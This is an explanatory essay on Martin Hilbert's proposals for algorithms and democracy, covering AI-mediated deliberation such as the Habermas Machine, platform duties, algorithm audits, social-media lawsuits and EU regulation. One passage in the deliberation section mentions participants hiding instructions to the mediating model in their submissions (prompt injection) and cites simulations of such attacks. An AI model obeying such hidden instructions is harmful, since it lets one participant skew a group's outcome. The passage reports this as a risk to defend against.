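His confidence in this idea varies. When he raised with Santillán Vásquez the idea of replacing Congress, he answered his own question with "I don't know". In the essay he warns against imagining a magic machine that takes in the people's will and produces sound laws, but he also writes that a representative's main task is to process information, that machines will eventually do it better, and that this is a good thing.

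The comparison leaves out how a network learns. It adjusts itself to reach a goal that someone has set, such as matching the correct labels on a million photographs, and there is no similar collection of correct laws to learn from. Hilbert relies on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels but doesn't decide what to do about them. In the health-care study, the software found that two issues diverged, and Hilbert worked out the deal himself.

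His own trial with written opinions shows another difficulty, which is that a model's answers depend on the text used to train it. His team trained a model on about 3,000 opinion articles about health care, representing each word as a position in a 50-dimensional space. They asked which of "man", "woman", "inhumane" and "Kevin" fitted least well with the others. The model picked "Kevin", while a model trained on a general collection of text from Google picked "inhumane". Hilbert remarks that both answers make sense and that anyone who uses such tools for democracy must be aware of the difference. In a legislature, whoever chose the training texts would have a good deal of power over the result.

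Hilbert was already calling for investment in democratic software in 2007, and he complains that the money goes into marketing and security instead. He imagined "deliberationware" that would let an unlimited number of citizens deliberate without representatives, and wrote that its design would be decisive.

### Can citizens appeal against an algorithm?

In the 2018 conversation that the Library of Congress published, Hilbert argued that people should be able to appeal an algorithm's decision as they can a court's ruling, and that another algorithm might reach a different conclusion. He also thinks software is easier to inspect than a brain. For example, a model trained on text from the web favored job applicants with European names over those with African American names, and researchers could inspect it to see which words it associated with each group. In the essay he goes further and calls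 algorithms the embodiment of the rule of law, because their preferences can and must be open to checking.

The historian Andrew Meade McGee objected that such systems create a technocratic barrier, because policymakers answer for the decisions but only a small group of trained experts can design, understand or revise the system that produces them. He also said that the system's rulings look neutral but depend on flawed data. Hilbert replied that technological advances are still key to improving the world. He later repeated that people must be able to appeal against a decision, whether a human judge or an AI made it.

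Appeals work well when software decides about one person, such as whether she qualifies for a benefit, because a judge can compare the decision with the law. They work poorly when software writes the law, because an appeal needs a standard to measure the decision against, and by Arrow's theorem several defensible methods can produce different results from the same opinions. If two algorithms produce different results for what the public wants, people still have to choose between them. The comparison with the rule of law has a similar weakness. Citizens can read a statute and know in advance what it requires, but even if engineers publish every number inside a neural network, people may not be able to say what rule it follows.

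### Collecting a will and forming one

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity rejects Hilbert's premise, though he does not name him. Innerarity (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a report for UNESCO, that democratic politics is "much more than mere information processing". Algorithms are good at reaching goals, but politics is where people argue about what the goals should be. People may change their minds as they argue, and he counts the freedom to reconsider one's preferences among those that democracy protects. He calls software that predicts what people want from their past behaviour "very conservative", because its predictions rest on the assumption that the future will repeat the past. He accepts that AI can help governments understand what people prefer and assess whether policies work.

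Hilbert can answer part of this. His deliberationware of 2007 was supposed to help citizens argue with one another as well as add up their views. He also told McGee that society, not the algorithm, must decide which differences between people, such as race or gender, the algorithm should ignore. But the plan to collect 30 million written answers has no stage at which anyone hears a counterargument. It also conflicts with his defense of representatives, whose job was to reach the conclusions that voters would reach if they had time to think. A network fed quick answers would give the government the same unconsidered opinions that Hilbert does not want politicians to take from Twitter.

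Using the digital footprint, which Hilbert's essay presents as a richer source than the vote, creates a further problem for his argument. He believes recommender algorithms shape what people click on and think, and some experiments support him. If he is right, clicks are poor evidence of what people freely want, and a government that relied on them would turn the platforms' influence into law. Manipulation can also distort votes and written answers, but a voter knows she is voting and can think first. She leaves most of her digital footprint without meaning to express any political view, on sites whose owners have an interest in what she does.

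### Tests of AI in deliberation

Researchers have since built something closer to Hilbert's deliberationware than to his artificial Congress. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published tests of the "Habermas Machine", which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its purpose is to find common ground in a group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

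1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a set of statements, for example 32, that might express what the group agrees on.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and picks a winner.
5. Participants criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it by the same procedure.

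The counting method follows Condorcet, so in the four-candidate example it would elect A, not the compromise candidate C. The machine can still find compromises because, unlike a ballot, it drafts new options.

More than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterward, and the results held up in a representative sample of the British population. The machine's developer belongs to one of the advertising companies that Hilbert criticizes, so his complaint about investment is less true than it was in 2019.

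The groups had at most five members, few enough for a human to mediate. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would split into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. This is very close to Hilbert's picture of democracy as a layered network, with the advantage that people could read the statement at every level. It is still a proposal, and with a thousand opinions it becomes hard to check whether a statement rests on views the model has invented. A system designed to win approval from so many people may also produce bland statements.

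Tessler and colleagues also discuss political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", in which mass participation, thoughtful deliberation and political equality conflict with one another. Hilbert's trade-off covers the first two. Equality depends on the second model predicting everyone's rankings equally well. If its predictions are less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English, those people lose influence in an election they don't see.

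Participants can also cheat by misstating their opinions to pull the result their way, or by hiding instructions to the model in what they write, an attack known as prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks with data from a British deliberation experiment and found that their success depended on how opinions were divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Defenses exist, but a government that invited 30 million people to write in would have to expect many attempts.

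Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by Volpe (2025) that software built to maximize agreement may work against deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) add that such technical fixes take the politics out of political questions. The same concern applies to Hilbert's preference for consensus candidates, since a minority may do better by keeping a conflict open than by accepting everyone's second choice.

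Even with a perfect mediator, citizens would still need time to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. *Habermolt* (2026) makes this point and proposes that AI representatives deliberate in their place. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue against such substitution. They start from the same trade-off as Hilbert, between meaningful deliberation for a few and superficial participation for many. But they say people become better informed and more tolerant by taking part, so AI should summarize, translate and moderate, and be kept separate from formal decisions. Tessler and colleagues likewise want the machine's statements to be proposals that people can reject. Beth Noveck (2025) similarly told a congressional subcommittee that AI should help Congress "listen better, learn faster, and govern more effectively".

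Hilbert's account of representation partly supports using AI delegates, because a voter who elects a legislator already hands over the work of thinking questions through. But she can hear the legislator's reasons, argue with them and vote for someone else. If an AI delegate only predicts her views from her past answers, its predictions can't account for a good argument that would have changed her mind.

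## What does he propose, and would it work?

Besides redesigning voting and parliaments, Hilbert wants platforms to have the same duties to their users that doctors have to patients. He also wants a public agency to test algorithms, courts to make companies pay for harm they cause, and citizens to notice how feeds affect them.

### A duty not to exploit

Hilbert's comparison of platforms with doctors, lawyers and priests resembles a 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Jack Balkin that American law treat companies like Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another person's interest. Patients have to tell a doctor embarrassing things and can't check her work, and Balkin argued that users are in a similar position with platforms. He would let companies make money from data but not use it against the people who supplied it. One of his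 examples of such misuse, borrowed from Jonathan Zittrain, was Facebook reminding people to vote only if it expects them to support the candidate it prefers.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in 2019, and their main point applies to Hilbert's version too. Patients pay a doctor to make them better, whereas Facebook gets its money from advertisers and earns more the longer its users stay. A weak duty of loyalty would leave that business as it is, and a strong one would end it. Khan and Pozen argued that lawmakers who want to end it should restrict targeted advertising or break up the largest companies. They added that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, but Balkin replied that a legal duty to users would come first because no company may break the law for its shareholders' sake.

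That reply addresses the shareholders but not the business model. Hilbert objects to the model itself, so he would need the strong version. He may be willing to accept the consequences, since he told La Nación that there is life after Google and Facebook. But even a loyal platform could harm democracy, because it would have to provide a feed full of contempt for the other party to a user who had thought about it calmly and wanted one.

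### An agency that tests algorithms

In La Tercera's *Martin Hilbert, experto en información, y su sombría predicción* (2024), Hilbert said that the government needs something like an "internal service" for algorithms, a name that recalls Chile's tax authority. Chilean headlines at the time called it a *Superintendencia de Algoritmos*, like the agencies that supervise the country's pension funds and health insurers. He said regulators would not need to know how Silicon Valley built an algorithm, but if it does harm, "we penalize it or close it".

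His team had already tried to estimate how much risk such an agency would find. In *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) combined 151 algorithmic audits from 33 studies. More than half of the audits tested YouTube. The researchers counted a recommendation as "bad" if it was potentially harmful, such as medical misinformation, extremist politics or videos unsafe for children, whether or not users liked it. Each study had its own criteria, so the seven researchers decided together how to translate them into a common standard.

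On average, 10.1 percent of the recommendations in an audit were bad, or 8.9 percent without three extreme cases. The median was 5.9 percent. In audits that also counted "good" recommendations, such as accurate information about vaccines, these averaged 24 percent. The paper does not claim that the bad recommendations harmed anyone.

The results depended on where an audit started:

| Starting content | Bad recommendations | Good recommendations |
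|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Good | 3.3% (9.5% with four audits of children's channels) | 37.5% |

Hilbert and colleagues conclude that algorithms pull users out of a "rabbit hole" of bad content more often than they trap them in it. They compare how often good recommendations follow good content (nearly 40 percent) with how often bad recommendations follow bad content (11 percent). But someone who starts with good content isn't in a rabbit hole. After bad content, 14.6 percent of recommendations are good and 10.5 percent are bad, a much smaller advantage. The low 3.3 percent figure also leaves out four audits that began on popular children's channels and followed autoplay to videos not made for children, the users Hilbert worries about most.

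The authors argue that the overall risk resembles that of food, which public agencies inspect. American authorities tolerate defects such as mold and insects in about 7 percent of samples. This comparison is weak, because the Food and Drug Administration sets those tolerances at levels it considers harmless. The authors also mention salmonella, which is a better parallel, but salmonella is known to make people ill, while the harm from a conspiracy video is still in dispute.

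A better argument for regulation is that the audits showed no correlation between good and bad recommendations. One set of search results was about 25 percent bad and 3 percent good, while others were more than 50 percent good and 2 percent bad. The searches covered different subjects, which may explain some of the gap, but companies can apparently reduce bad recommendations without making their products less useful.

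The average of 8 to 10 percent would make a poor legal limit. It combines audits, many of which deliberately searched for bad content, so it does not measure what ordinary users see. It also does not show who is exposed. Hilbert's figure of three minutes of conspiracy videos per hour on YouTube could mean that every viewer sees three minutes, or that one viewer in twenty watches nothing else and the rest see none. With two billion viewers, the second case would mean 100 million people watching only conspiracy theories. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found a pattern closer to the second case among Americans, with a small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments doing most of the viewing of extremist channels, often as subscribers. YouTube could halve the audit average without changing what these people watch.

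To find them, an agency would need the companies' records, though Hilbert is right that it could do without the code. His team points out that health authorities can study the effects of Coca-Cola without knowing the recipe. They make the same argument about medicines, but it fails there because manufacturers have to tell the regulator what a drug contains and submit their trial results. Platforms have evidence comparable to those results. According to *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from the Georgetown University technology policy institute KGI, documents from American lawsuits show that companies track in detail how particular features affect minors, including compulsive and late-night use. An outside audit with test accounts cannot reveal these effects.

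The power to close an algorithm is also dangerous in a democracy. More than two thirds of the 151 audits concerned misinformation or political radicalization, so an agency that punished bad recommendations would often be judging political speech. A government could use this power against platforms popular with the opposition. The agency would be safer if it focused on questions that don't require political judgments, such as how a platform treats children.

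### What the algorithms can tell about minors

Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues (2025), in *#BigTech @Minors*, tested this with accounts that gave a false age but behaved like minors on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. The platforms adjusted their recommendations after a single session. Accounts that behaved like 8-year-olds received almost seven times as much content for children as those that behaved like 16-year-olds. Accounts that behaved like struggling teenagers received over 30 percent more problematic content and over 70 percent more distressing content than those that behaved like other teenagers.

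The study weakens the excuse that a platform can't protect children who lie about their birthday, since the platform already adjusts content and commercial offers to their behavior. The excuse matters because American law bars companies from collecting the personal data of children under 13 without a parent's consent, but holds general-audience sites responsible only if they actually know a user's age. The study does not prove that anyone at the companies knows which users are eight, because software can offer cartoons to people who watch cartoons without estimating their age.

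Platforms would have to profile every user to find the children, yet Hilbert objects to profiling. They would also misclassify some adults. A rule could limit the damage by letting companies use these inferences only to protect users, not to sell them things.

### The courts

Hilbert told La Tercera in 2024 that he was involved in many American lawsuits against social media companies and described himself as an independent expert who explains how algorithms work. He did not say which cases he meant. In Los Angeles, the plaintiffs proposed eleven experts on whether social media can harm minors. The Superior Court of California's ruling on them, *Social Media Cases* (2025), lists Hilbert's co-author Drew Cingel but not Hilbert.

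The first of these cases went to trial in 2026. A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing the two services and in failing to warn users. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive, and assigned 70 percent of the liability to Meta. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed appeals in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

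The appeals will probably depend on whether a court can separate a platform's design from its content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers challenged features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction "illusory", because choosing and arranging content is what publishers do. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, compares the feed to a slot machine that has a record of a player's favorite games and spins the next round automatically.

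Hilbert sides with Dickinson. He told La Tercera that the recommender algorithm, unlike the content, is the company's own product and therefore its responsibility. But his meta-analysis counts harmful content. The Los Angeles judge held that companies are not liable for allowing such content on their platforms, so a high percentage of bad recommendations would not by itself prove a case. It also would not show that the recommendations caused harm. Hilbert told La Tercera that algorithms had driven children to suicide against their will, but according to his meta-analysis, the link between recommendations and harm still needs research.

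The lawsuits have nevertheless produced something close to the regulator he proposes. In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Under the agreement, teenagers get a two-hour daily limit on Facebook and Instagram combined and can choose a feed without personalization. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that an independent auditor will have access to company data, systems and staff. That access solves the problem of missing records, at least for one company and its teenage users. The audits last five years, according to the privacy group EPIC, and about 30 percent of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms.

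Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) estimates that the settlement is about 1 percent of Meta's expected revenue over the ten years of payments. Courts can order larger payments. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, and the company said it would appeal. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta also settled that month with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, which left Snap as the only defendant.

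These cases concern injured teenagers and misled consumers. A voter can't easily sue over a feed that has made the electorate angrier, so litigation does little to address the harm to democracy that Hilbert first warned about.

### The law in Chile and the European Union

Hilbert wants Chile to go much further than the neurorights law he praised. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that a headset had recorded from a former senator's brain. Recommender algorithms work from clicks and viewing time, so the amendment does not clearly cover them. An AI bill that the president sent to Congress in 2024 could cover them. The *Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024) defines AI to include systems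 whose recommendations can influence virtual spaces. The lower house passed the bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

The European Union already has much of what Hilbert wants. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and assess the risks they pose to elections and minors. They must also pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

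Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This is close to Hilbert's duty not to exploit, but it applies only if the system distorts behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. Spending an evening on YouTube without meaning to would hardly count. A separate EU law, in force since October 2025, addresses his original complaint about campaigns. It lets online political advertisers target people only with data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply.

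### Training the user

Hilbert has also tried to educate the public himself, through online courses on digital technology and social change and a Spanish lecture series on "algorithmification". During the pandemic he recommended "digital disinfection". He told La Nación that after a risky encounter with an algorithm, people should wash their minds for at least 20 seconds and cover their mouths before passing anything on. They should ask what reaction a post is meant to provoke and why they want to click. He was encouraged that interest in meditation had doubled in Latin America since 2019, to 20 percent of women and 10 percent of men.

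He also cited studies in which people gave up Facebook for four weeks. He said that their political polarization fell sharply, they became more involved in politics, and their symptoms of depression and anxiety declined. The four-week break matches an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020), who paid a random group of Americans to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 midterm elections. Hilbert is right about depression and anxiety, though overall well-being rose by only 0.09 standard deviations. Polarization on political issues fell by a modest 0.16 standard deviations, and hostility toward the other party did not measurably change. He is wrong about political involvement, because the people who left Facebook followed politics less, knew less about the news and were no more likely to vote.

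Before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger trial, in which some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks. This time the effects on polarization were close to zero, and political participation fell, mostly online. The users' mood improved, but by even less than in 2018. In Bosnia, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) found that people who left Facebook for a week thought worse of other ethnic groups, mainly if they lived in places with little ethnic mixing. Facebook may have been one of the few ways they could meet people from those groups.

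Literacy training has better evidence behind it. Guanxiong Huang and colleagues (2024) pooled 49 experiments with about 81,000 participants and found that media literacy lessons clearly helped people tell true from false information. In the Indian state of Bihar, Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues (2025) tested a four-session classroom course with about 13,500 teenagers. The students were still better at judging information four months later, and their parents had improved too. But these courses teach people to judge claims, and much of what Hilbert fears from a feed, such as envy or a wasted evening, does not depend on false claims. The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* makes a similar point, drawing on interviews with 27 British teenagers. It calls for policy to address repeated exposure to the content that algorithms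 select.

Hilbert's advice also seems to contradict his claim that a YouTube viewer's brain has no chance against the algorithm. If that were literally true, asking people to pause would be useless. His hygiene rules partly avoid this contradiction because they apply after watching and before sharing, when the next video is no longer competing for attention. But he also wants people to ask why they feel like clicking, which they would have to do while using the feed.

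The evidence suggests that people have some control, mostly when they decide in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. When they let people set limits for the following day, use of the most tempting apps fell by 16 percent, but those people had volunteered for a study. Meta correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would ignore an optional feature reminding them to take a break, and other screen-time tools reduced use by at most 5 percent, according to KGI.

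Changing the product requires less effort from people. In a small study described by Scientific American, a browser extension that removed infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations cut use by about 21 minutes a day, and some participants liked the sites better without those features. The Meta settlement applies the same idea to teenagers by making the daily limit a default that only a parent can relax. For adults, a law could require platforms to keep autoplay off unless the user turns it on. Users could still watch as much as they liked, but they would have to choose each video.
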